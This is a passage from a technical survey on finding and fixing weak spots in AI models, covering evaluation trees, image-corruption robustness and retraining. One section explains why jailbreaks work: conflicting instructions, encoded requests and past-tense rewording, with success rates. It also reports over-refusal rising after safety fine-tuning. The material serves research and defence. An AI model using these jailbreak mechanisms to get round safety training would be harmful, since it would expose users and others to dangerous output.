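To extract the weaknesses, the user sets an accuracy threshold $\tau$, and EvalTree runs a binomial test at each node to check whether accuracy is significantly below $\tau$ (p < 0.05). EvalTree reports a node as a weakness only if the node and every child with at least 20 questions meet this criterion. Otherwise, it continues down the tree. It doesn't search below a reported node, so the reported weaknesses never overlap.

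Suppose $\tau$ is 40% and a model gets 60 of 200 algebra questions right. The p-value is about 0.002, so algebra passes the test for weakness. The model got 38 of the 80 basic arithmetic questions right and 22 of the 120 abstract algebra questions. Basic arithmetic doesn't pass, so EvalTree doesn't report algebra. It goes down a level and reports abstract algebra if the large children of abstract algebra also pass.

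The check on children makes the reports more specific, but it can hide a broad weakness. Suppose instead that the 200 algebra questions fall into ten groups of 20, and the model gets six right in each. Algebra as a whole is still clearly below 40%. But a group of 20 passes only if the model gets three or fewer right, so none of the ten passes, and EvalTree reports nothing unless a smaller group further down does. A team should look at the scores near the top of the tree as well as the list of weaknesses.

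Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests, and leave users to account for it when choosing $\tau$. A lower $\tau$ reduces false alarms but, unlike a correction such as Holm's, gives no known limit on them. They did check accuracy on new questions belonging to the reported weaknesses. It was usually below $\tau$, and generally fell as they lowered $\tau$.

Zeng and colleagues also compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff gives a language model 50 failures and 50 successes and has it identify what the failures have in common. QualEval sorts all the questions into a single layer of 20 skills. Because nobody knows a real model's full list of weaknesses, they invented a model with ten weaknesses. In one version, it answered 70% of ordinary questions correctly, 14% of those involving one weakness, and 2.8% of those involving two. The table shows the results when each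 method reported ten weaknesses.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision is the share of questions under the reported weaknesses that involve a planted one, and recall is the share of questions under the planted weaknesses that the reported weaknesses also cover. F1 combines the two. The older methods have high recall because their descriptions are broad. For example, one planted weakness was using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree identified this weakness specifically, while QualEval reported trouble with solving equations in general. Descriptions this broad cover nearly everything, so they give little help in choosing training data.

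### Training on the weaknesses that EvalTree found

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether a more precise list of weaknesses leads to better training data. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 48.70% on 1,000 MATH test questions. With $\tau$ at 40%, EvalTree found nine weaknesses using 4,000 other MATH questions. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new problems with solutions, each aimed at one of these weaknesses picked at random. For comparison, it wrote another 128 from a general description of the benchmark's mathematics, and 128 for each of the older methods. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each set and repeated the training with five random seeds.

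Training on the problems guided by EvalTree raised accuracy by 3.72 points to 52.42%. This was 2.5 times the gain from the general description, which implies that the general description added about 1.5 points. The same experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, used DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B and five weaknesses. EvalTree's guidance raised that model's accuracy on 400 test problems from 29.20% to 36.90%. In both experiments, EvalTree's guidance produced the largest gain, slightly more than training on questions taken directly from the benchmark.

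The ratio of 2.5 reflects a difference of only about 2.2 points, or 22 of the 1,000 questions. It is also sensitive to small changes, and would have been 1.5 if general guidance had gained one more point. The published standard errors, about 0.3 points, cover variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of test questions.

The results also depend partly on how the tree is built. When Zeng and colleagues used a different clustering algorithm, the trained model scored slightly higher on MATH (52.88%) but lower on DS-1000 (33.36%).

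EvalTree can also point to a fault in the test. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a node about ethical and sensitive communication. An automated filter flagged 19.5% of the requests there as toxic, compared with 4.7% overall. When one answer was toxic and the other was not, voters at that node chose the toxic one 87% of the time. GPT-4 was losing votes for refusing. Retraining it to correct this apparent weakness would have made it less safe.

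### Trees built from results and from grading criteria

EvalTree groups questions by meaning, and a model may find some questions in a group easy and others hard. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, use the model's results to choose the groups. At each node, a language model proposes several ways to divide the questions, such as by topic or solution method, without seeing how any model answered them. For a single tested model, TIDE scores a division of the questions $B$ into groups $B_k$ by how much it reduces the variance $V$ of the model's scores:

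$$\text{gain} = V(B)-\sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{|B|}\,V(B_k)$$

If a model answers half the questions correctly, the variance is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. Dividing the questions into two equal groups with accuracies of 80% and 20% lowers it to 0.16, a gain of 0.09. If both groups have an accuracy of 50%, the gain is zero. With several models, TIDE also gives higher scores to divisions that show differences between the models. It gives lower scores to lopsided divisions, which could otherwise score highest by isolating a few questions.

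Choosing groups by their results makes it easier to fit chance patterns, so Chen and colleagues built each tree on 1,500 questions and checked it on another 1,500. They used a rank correlation to measure whether the weak groups kept the same order of severity, and they also measured how far accuracy in those groups fell below the overall score. The table shows their results averaged over five models.

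| Benchmark | Rank correlation: TIDE / EvalTree | Accuracy drop in points: TIDE / EvalTree |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.86 / 0.37 | 5.2 / 6.5 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 0.93 / 0.06 | 24.8 / 14.4 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 0.89 / 0.72 | 6.8 / 1.2 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.87 / 0.40 | 14.8 / 1.6 |

TIDE's ranking of weak groups by severity was more stable than EvalTree's on every benchmark, although EvalTree found groups on which models did slightly worse on MMLU-Pro. A stable ranking matters a great deal to a team that can make only one or two repairs. EvalTree's correlation on MMLU-Pro covers four models, because for the fifth it returned a weak group that contained no test questions.

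The individual findings need more caution. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8% on contract law and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%. Those figures equal 7/9 and 8/9, so the group may contain as few as nine questions, in which case the scores differ by only one question.

Groups of questions can also be too coarse, because one long answer may be right in some respects and wrong in others. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the tree from grading criteria, such as whether a legal answer cites the controlling statute. Its data contain 1,161 finance and legal prompts with 20,443 criteria. A node can count as a weakness only if it has more than 30 criteria. This is less evidence than the same number of separate prompts would give, because each prompt has about 18 criteria and those graded on the same answer are not independent.

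CRAFT generated about 1,000 training examples aimed at each model's weak nodes and fine-tuned four small open models. For comparison, the paper did the same with weaknesses found by EvalTree and with randomly chosen prompts. It tested the trained models on 13 other finance and legal benchmarks, a harder check than new questions from the same benchmark. CRAFT had the best average in finance for all four models and in law for three. For the fourth, its legal score was within the range of variation of the best alternative. The reported variation comes from sampling each trained model's answers several times, so it doesn't show how much the ranking would change if the training were repeated.

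## Working out why a weak spot is weak

Suppose the carmaker has confirmed that its classifier misreads small speed-limit signs in thick fog. The low score alone doesn't tell the team whether more foggy photographs would help. It could have any of at least five causes, and each calls for a different remedy:

- The training data contained few or no foggy signs, so the team should add some.
- The model relies on a fragile cue, such as fine edges that fog blurs, although the shapes of the digits are still visible. The team needs to change the training so that the model uses the shapes.
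- The fog has destroyed the information, though a better camera might capture it.
- The label is wrong or, for a language model, the judge is. The team should correct the test and leave the model alone.
- The model lacks the capacity for the task, for example because it shrinks each picture until the digits are a few pixels wide. It needs a different design.

These causes can overlap. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) suggests that models are fragile because nothing in ordinary training pushes them to be robust. A model can rely on any cue that works on the training images, so missing data often leads it to rely on a fragile one.

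Rechecking a sample of labels or judged responses by hand usually takes the least effort, so it makes sense to start there. Telling the other causes apart requires experiments.

### Comparing the model with people

If people can read the foggy signs that the model can't, the images still contain the information needed to read them, but if people fail too, that information may be gone.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared neural networks with 7,718 online participants on 14 image corruptions. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 broad categories. The researchers mapped the models' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories. No participant saw the same photograph twice.

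They graded each picture by how much visible information it had lost, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of by the corruption's setting. The same increase in brightness can hide an object in a bright photograph and reveal one in a dark photograph. If $s^h(v)$ and $s^m(v)$ are the accuracy of people and of the model at visual change $v$, the model's score relative to people is

$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1-\frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\ s^h(v)-s^m(v)\big)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s^h(v)\,dv}$$

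If people average 70% over the whole range and their lead over the model averages 14 points, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as people at every level. None of the models tested matched people over the whole range, though a few were slightly more accurate than people at some levels.

People coped about equally well with different kinds of noise, but models did not. If a model fails on only one of two noises that people find equally hard, the noise is unlikely to have caused the failure by removing information from the input.

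Human failure is weaker evidence, because models can use information that people can't see. Yin and colleagues filtered everything except very fine detail out of ImageNet pictures, then trained and tested classifiers on them. The pictures looked almost blank, but accuracy was still above 50%. People can also do better with more time than the 200-millisecond limit allows. And choosing among 16 categories is easier than telling a 30 from an 80, so the carmaker should give people the same task as its model.

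### Testing one frequency at a time

The Fourier heat map tests whether a model depends on fine detail or on broad patterns of light and dark. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up the broad patterns, and high-frequency waves make up edges and texture. Yin and colleagues add one wave at a time to a test image $X$:

$$\widetilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave pattern scaled to length 1, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The model's error is measured over many images for each wave and plotted on a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. Regions of high error show which frequencies the model is sensitive to.

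A second plot shows which frequencies a corruption changes. It plots the average strength of each wave in the difference between each clean image and its corrupted version. Noise changes relatively high frequencies, while fog and contrast mostly change low ones, which helps explain why training on noise can make a model worse in fog. If the model is sensitive to the frequencies that a corruption changes, it is reasonable to suspect that the model relies on a fragile cue.

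For CIFAR-10, the ordinary model was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The researchers then trained a model with a filter that removed fine detail from its input. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% under glass blur and from 73.2% to 91.6% under pixelation. The blurred images therefore still contained enough information to classify most of them, but the ordinary model had been relying on the wrong part of it. The filter also lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 92.4% on clean images and from 82.3% to 69.2% under reduced contrast.

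The heat map is a poor predictor of accuracy in fog. Yin and colleagues created "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and trained a model on it. The model's heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy in actual fog fell at every severity, from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, because natural images carry more of their content in the broad patterns. The arrangement of the waves also matters, and random noise doesn't reproduce fog's arrangement.

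A team also shouldn't rely on a sensitivity map made for another model. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, calculated sensitivity from models' gradients and found that it depends on the data set, the training method and the architecture.

### Re-estimating the normalization statistics

A corruption such as fog can leave a model's learned features usable but shift their scale. The normalization layers still rescale activations with means and variances stored from the training images, so later layers receive values outside the range they were trained on.

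The correction that Schneider and colleagues use blends statistics from the corrupted images with the stored ones:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

The stored mean is $\mu_s$, the mean over $n$ corrupted images is $\mu_t$, and $N$ sets how much weight the stored value keeps. The same weighting applies to the variance. The learned weights don't change, so a gain in accuracy means that useful features survived the corruption.

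Correcting the shifted means and variances lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 when all 50,000 images in each condition were used. Even one image lowered it to 71.4, and eight lowered it to 65.0. With all the images, accuracy rose by 11.5 points to 50.7%, which is less than a third of the roughly 37 points lost to corruption. Schneider and colleagues' conclusion that shifted means and variances explain most of the damage from corruption therefore seems too strong for this model.

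The correction barely helped on two other test sets. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, error stayed above 99%. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects, it fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. The researchers infer that the main problem on these sets is the model's features, which would require new training to fix.

But a null result doesn't always mean bad features. When all the ImageNet-C corruptions and severities were shuffled together, the correction barely lowered error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. The images and the network hadn't changed, but one set of averages couldn't suit so many corruptions at once. The carmaker should therefore run this probe on fog alone, with the usual mix of signs. The correction also didn't help a large network that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Its mCE rose from an already low 45.7 to 47.3, perhaps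 because the broader training had already removed the shift.

Robust features can also disappear during training. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, fitted a simple classifier to each layer's output and compared its accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Augmentation narrowed the gap in the deep layers but hardly changed it in the early ones. The early layers' features were most stable under corruption near the start of training, then became less stable. Freezing those layers partway through training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 3.3 points to 42.5% without any new data. Resetting them to an earlier state and continuing at a low learning rate gave 43.1%. A team that sees this pattern may gain more from changing the training schedule than from collecting more images.

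### Inoculation by fine-tuning

You can test directly whether missing data is the cause by training the model on a little of that data. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) take a model that does well on its original test and badly on a harder "challenge" test. They fine-tune it on a small number of challenge examples, stop when accuracy on the original development data has not improved for five passes, and score it on unseen examples from both sets.

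| Original score | Challenge score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Rises to nearly the same level | The original training data lacked variety |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model itself has a weakness |
| Falls | May or may not rise | The two data sets conflict in some way |

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" took models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and fine-tuned them on a few examples from challenge sets. One challenge set added the words "and true is true" to the second sentence. After fine-tuning on 100 of these examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training set, a model called ESIM had closed more than 90% of the gap between its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge set. It also kept its original accuracy. Fine-tuning barely helped with spelling errors, even for a version of ESIM that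 could read individual letters, which suggests that the weakness lies in the model rather than in its training data.

The third outcome can reveal a flaw in the challenge test. On questions involving numbers, training on 100 examples closed ESIM's entire gap, but its accuracy on the original test fell substantially. ESIM almost certainly hadn't learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules scored above 80% on that challenge set. For example, 35% of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same answer.

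These models are old, but the third outcome also occurred with a newer one, RoBERTa. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned it on 100 to 300 altered questions about tables, and it improved on the altered tests but got worse on the original ones. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) examines the related concern that fine-tuning may fit artifacts of the challenge set.

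The first outcome can mislead for the same reason. If the carmaker fine-tunes and tests on fog from the same generator, the model may have learned only the generator's quirks. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also shows, in deliberately artificial language models, that training can change which of several behaviours a model displays while leaving them all intact, so the old one could return under other conditions.

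The second outcome doesn't prove limited capacity either, because more examples or different training settings might have worked. A team should try both before switching to a new architecture.

### Two explanations for jailbreaks

A language model often gives a harmful answer because its safety training failed, rather than because it lacks the ability to do the task. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons for such failures.

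A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because of *competing objectives* or *mismatched generalization*. Objectives compete because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a request in which refusing would conflict with the first two aims. Generalization is mismatched because a model learns from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a request in a format in which it never learned to refuse.

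To test for competing objectives, Wei and colleagues compared attacks with versions in which they neutralised or reversed the conflicting instruction. On 32 harmful requests, an attack that told GPT-4 how to begin its reply succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 6% when the opening was neutral. An attack that discouraged the usual wording of refusals succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 0% when they reversed the instruction. The first comparison is only seven successes against two, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 0.06. The second comparison is eight successes against none, which gives a p-value of 0.008.

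Encoded requests provide evidence for mismatched generalization. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear reply to 91% of them, apparently because it couldn't decode them. GPT-4 could decode them, and gave harmful replies to 34%. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that scale alone fixes neither cause. They couldn't inspect the companies' training data, and call their confirmation indirect. Their strongest attacks also combined both causes, so a team can't always assign a failure to just one.

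A team can address mismatched generalization by adding refusals in the missing format. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to change the training itself to address competing objectives, for example by including human values from pretraining onwards.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested the first remedy. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but 74 succeeded within 20 attempts when reworded in the past tense. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to refuse reworded versions of half the requests and tested it on the other half. When refusals made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, the success rate fell to zero, but over-refusal on borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up 2%, the success rate was 24% and over-refusal was 6%.

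The model could therefore learn to refuse these requests, which points to missing data. But the test reworded new requests in the same way, so it doesn't show whether the model would resist a different rewording. The original cause is also uncertain. Putting the requests in the future tense succeeded only 25% of the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest this may be because the safety data contained more future or hypothetical requests, or because the model treats questions about the past as harmless history. If the second explanation is right, the model relies on a fragile cue.

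Recent work supports mismatched generalization but suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety training in widely used languages did not reliably carry over to languages that had no training data. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate safe and unsafe behaviour about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. Adding safety examples may therefore help less than a team expects.

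*HARC* (2026) found that in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the internal signal for recognising harm separates from the signal for refusing. It hypothesises that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still recognises the harm. If so, retraining needs to strengthen the link between the two signals, because teaching the model to recognise more kinds of harm would not fix the fault. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that an attack that works on one model is more likely to work on another if their internal representations are similar, and argues that the flaw is more fundamental than gaps in safety training.

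### Tracing a fragile cue to the training data

In text, a team can test for a fragile cue by changing the wording or format of a question without changing its meaning. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, did this with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data. They rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of a data-extraction exercise from that data. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, changed little, so the questions had probably not become harder and the cause was likely in Tülu 3's training.

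They also built a tool that traces a bad response to its likely source. It describes the response's fault, finds the 1,000 training responses most similar in that respect, and counts how many of their prompts share each feature. When Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code, the shared feature was elaborate vocabulary, which appeared in 831 of the 1,000 prompts. One coding data set contained 85% of the uses of "elucidate", one such word.

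A match between a model's mistakes and its training data is only a correlation until someone changes the data and retrains the model. Tülu 3 had learned from about 250 examples to reject false claims about who invented something, but it also rejected true ones. Removing those examples, or adding true claims with correct answers, made this mistake less common. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

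*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to the same mechanism. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, so the harmless phrases in those requests also become triggers for refusal. Adding more refusals to the training data without addressing these triggers could make over-refusal worse.

### Good scores that come from not understanding

Limited capacity can also hide a weak spot. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model with no extra training refused all 500 harmful requests in Hausa. But a judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and the model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. It often failed to engage with the Hausa text at all.

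A model can seem safe because it doesn't understand harmful requests, which *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) calls "safety-by-failure". PALO, a model that handles both text and images, looked safest in Bengali and Urdu, but it didn't understand the requests in those languages and so seldom refused them. Qwen3-VL was safer overall but still had weaknesses in both languages. As with encoded requests, testing the model on harmless requests in the same language would expose the problem. A team that improves a model's language ability should then repeat the safety test.

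### Choosing a remedy

The table marks which links researchers have tested and which are rules of thumb.

| Symptom | Probe | Likely remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or judgements look wrong | Recheck a sample by hand | Correct the test and rescore | Rule of thumb |
| People fail on the same inputs | Give people the model's exact task | Improve the sensor or limit use in those conditions | Rule of thumb |
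| The model fails when fine detail changes | Fourier heat map and the corruption's frequencies | Train the model to use broader patterns | Tested by Yin and colleagues on noise and blur; unreliable for fog |
| The model fails under one steady corruption | Re-estimate normalization statistics | Do the same in deployment | Tested by Schneider and colleagues on ImageNet-C |
| A few examples close the gap at no cost | Inoculation | Add more varied training data | Gap closure tested by Liu and colleagues; wider benefit is a rule of thumb |
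| A few examples change nothing | Inoculation with more data and other settings | Change the model's design | Rule of thumb |
| The gap closes but original accuracy falls | Look for simple rules that pass the test | Repair or rebalance the challenge data | Shortcut found by Liu and colleagues; remedy is a rule of thumb |
| An attack relies on a conflicting instruction | Remove or reverse the instruction | Change the training priorities | Probe tested by Wei and colleagues; remedy is a rule of thumb |
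| The model understands a format but doesn't refuse in it | Send harmless requests in that format | Add refusals there, mixed with ordinary conversations | Remedy tested by Andriushchenko and Flammarion for one rewording; over-refusal rose |
| Irrelevant wording changes the answer | Reword, trace the cue, retrain without it | Remove or balance the examples responsible | Tested by Murray and colleagues on Tülu 3 |
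| Few unsafe replies, but poor answers to harmless requests | Send harmless requests in the same language | Improve language ability, then retest safety | Problem shown in Hausa; remedy is a rule of thumb |

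## Retraining image models on the corruptions they fail

Suppose the carmaker finds that its classifier misreads foggy signs because the training data had almost none. The obvious remedy is to add fog to the training images. The team still has to decide how thick to make the fog and whether to add other corruptions, and check that the classifier doesn't get worse on other images.

### Whether training on one corruption helps with others

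If training on foggy images also helped with rainy ones, the team could fix several weaknesses at once. Early studies had mixed results on how often this happens.

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took a network trained only on sharp photographs and fine-tuned it on a mix of sharp and blurred ones. After three passes through the data, the network recovered most of the accuracy it had lost to blur. The training also partly carried over to other kinds of blur. Networks trained on camera shake did significantly better on out-of-focus images and on images of moving subjects. This result is more encouraging than Hendrycks and Dietterich's warning that training on one kind of blur may fail to generalise to others.

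Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) reported less encouraging results in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions, then tested it on the others. Training on one distortion didn't generally help with the rest. They also trained networks on equal shares of uniform noise and one other distortion, but the mixture didn't generally help either.

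Two years later, Rusak and colleagues reported that training on simple noise did carry over to other corruptions. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of its training images and compared it with models trained in other ways. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Training | All 15 corruptions (%) | The 12 that aren't noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 39.2 | 42.3 |
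| Speckle noise | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Gaussian noise at ImageNet-C's five strengths | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise at one tuned strength | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Pixel attacks | 29.1 | 32.0 |

Rusak and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the strength of the noise. Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger noise, which can make a network overfit to that particular noise. Ford and colleagues, who saw only a small benefit, used weaker noise, which may leave the images too similar to clean ones. The best standard deviation for ResNet-50 was about 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Training at ImageNet-C's five strengths gave nearly the same overall score but helped less with the other corruptions.

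By varying only the strength of the noise, Rusak and colleagues showed that it matters. But it may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in other ways. Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch, while Rusak and colleagues started with a trained network and kept half the images clean.

The benefit was also much smaller outside the noise family. The averages in the table imply that the tuned noise raised accuracy on the three noise corruptions by 32 points, from about 27% to 59%. The average gain on the other 12 corruptions was 4.8 points. Noise training can therefore help with other corruptions, but it is unlikely to fix a serious weakness on fog.

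### AugMix

A team can also train on a wide variety of mild image changes without first diagnosing the model's weaknesses. AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2020, works this way. It is the usual baseline for targeted methods, some of which build on it.

AugMix makes several altered versions of an image and blends them with the original:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,h_i(x)$$

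Each $h_i$ is a short chain of randomly chosen edits, such as a rotation followed by a reduction in the number of colours. The weights $w_i$ are random and sum to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original remains. Blending produces varied but still recognisable images.

The second part of AugMix is a consistency loss. The model makes a prediction for the original image and for two mixed versions of it, and training penalises differences between the three sets of probabilities. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three sets are identical. A model that gives "stop sign" a probability of 95% on the original and 55% on a mixed version is penalised even though it classifies both correctly.

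Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues designed AugMix without edits that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes in contrast and brightness. Rusak and colleagues point out that one edit it does use, reducing the number of colours, looks similar to ImageNet-C's JPEG compression. In their comparison, a model trained with AugMix scored 48.3% on ImageNet-C, slightly below one trained with tuned Gaussian noise. On the 12 corruptions that aren't noise, the AugMix model scored 50.4%, 3.3 points higher than the Gaussian noise model.

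### REVa adds the worst corruption from each family

AugMix applies the same edits whatever a model's weaknesses are. Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2025), in *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models*, use test results to change the list. Their method, REVa, has four steps:

1. Add random noise to each training image 50 times. A noisy copy scores zero if the model classifies it correctly, and otherwise scores the probability that the model gave to its wrong answer. The images with the highest average scores in each class are the most fragile, and REVa keeps as many of them as there are images in the ordinary test set.
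2. Apply 15 corruptions and six attacks to these fragile images, and divide the model's error under each one by its error on clean test images.
3. Pick the corruption with the highest ratio in each of four families (weather, digital, blur and noise), and add it to AugMix's list of edits at severity 3.
4. Retrain on the original images, the AugMix versions and attacked versions.

Dividing by clean error can make comparisons between models misleading, but it doesn't change the ranking in the second step, because all the ratios for one model have the same denominator.

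For AllConvNet, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the worst corruptions in each of the four families were frost, contrast, glass blur and Gaussian noise. Shot noise had a higher ratio than frost, but REVa left it out because Gaussian noise already represented its family. Choosing one corruption per family stops near-duplicates from filling the list.

The choice of fragile images may distort the ranking. REVa selects images that the model misclassifies after random noise, so noise will look worse on them than on typical images. Picking one corruption per family limits this effect. Some choices also depend on very small differences. For a ResNet-18, defocus blur ranked above glass blur with a ratio of 3.308 compared with 3.297, a difference of about 0.2 percentage points of error.

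The retraining loss adds a term for attacks to the AugMix loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\beta\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}},p_{\text{mix}})+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{adv}},y)$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_{\text{mix}}$ and $p_{\text{adv}}$ are the model's predictions for the original, mixed and attacked images, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\mathrm{JS}$ is the consistency penalty. Nuhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to half of AugMix's usual weight to give attacks and corruptions equal priority.

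To find out what the added corruptions contributed, they trained a second version that kept the attack term but used AugMix's default edits. The table shows average error over the 15 corruptions, without dividing by AlexNet's error. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Model and test | Ordinary (%) | AugMix (%) | REVa with default edits (%) | REVa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10-C | 27.5 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 9.0 |
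| WideResNet, CIFAR-100-C | 52.5 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 32.6 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100-C | 57.0 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 39.4 |
| Swin V2, ImageNet-100-C | 30.1 | 27.5 | 28.7 | 23.7 |

With the default edits, the models did slightly worse than with plain AugMix, so the attack term didn't reduce corruption error. The improvement came from the added corruptions, which are also in the test, so the scores alone can't show that the models would handle new ones.

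The comparison also doesn't show that the diagnosis was useful, because Nuhu and colleagues didn't try adding four corruptions chosen at random, one from each family. If that had worked equally well, the team could have skipped the first two steps.

On CIFAR-10-C, the benefit spread to other corruptions in the same family. AllConvNet improved on all 15 corruptions compared with the version that used default edits, including two kinds of noise that weren't on the list. On CIFAR-100-C, it got worse under motion blur and defocus blur. Nuhu and colleagues suggest that training on glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, made the model concentrate on local distortions. If so, training on the worst corruption in a family can make a model worse on others in that family.

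A Wilcoxon signed-rank test across the 15 corruptions showed no significant difference between REVa and AugMix for the two models on ImageNet-100-C (p = 0.08 and 0.14) or for two of the three on CIFAR-100-C (p = 0.30 and 0.27). If ResNet-18 had improved on all 15 corruptions, the p-value would have been below 0.001. Its average error fell by seven points, so it probably improved a lot on some corruptions and got worse on others. A team should check the results for each corruption before relying on the average.

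### Turning a ranking into a training plan for plant images

Chaurakoti and Kar (2026), in *Perturbation-Aware Diffusion-Guided Hybrid Segmentation for Robust and Annotation-Efficient Plant Stress Phenotyping*, took a similar approach with models that outline diseased tissue in photographs of plants. They applied 18 changes to the validation images, ranked the changes by how much they hurt one model, and used the ranking to set priorities for retraining. Training began with mild changes and moved to stronger ones that matched the worst failures.

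The table gives mean intersection over union (mIoU) for some of these changes. Intersection over union for a class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, and mIoU is the average over classes.

| Change to the image | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 71.7 | 1.0 |
| Greyscale | 44.8 | 63.8 | 18.9 |
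| Fog | 62.5 | 71.5 | 9.1 |
| Blocks of the image removed | 64.8 | 68.3 | 3.6 |
| Shadow | 67.4 | 71.0 | 3.6 |
| Noise | 68.2 | 69.9 | 1.7 |
| Motion blur | 69.8 | 71.0 | 1.1 |
| Higher contrast | 70.3 | 70.9 | 0.5 |

The model's score rose most under the four changes that had lowered it most. But its score on unaltered images also rose by a point, perhaps just because the model had trained for longer. The score rose by about the same amount under motion blur and by less under higher contrast, so neither gain is good evidence of added robustness. The scores under fog and greyscale rose by far more than a point, though Chaurakoti and Kar didn't compare their plan with the same amount of training on untargeted changes.

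The ranking also shows why damage alone is a poor guide to retraining priorities. Greyscale did the most damage by a wide margin, but few farm cameras take greyscale pictures. Colour is also evidence of disease in a leaf, so a model that ignored it might do worse in ordinary use. Fog came second and would probably be a better place to start for a camera in a field.

### How severe the training corruption should be

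A sweep shows the severity at which a model starts to fail, but the noise experiments suggest that training at exactly that level isn't always best. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that the best level also depends on the type of weather. They used a learned generator to add snow or rain to pictures of road signs, and trained some classifiers at severity 2 and others at severity 5.

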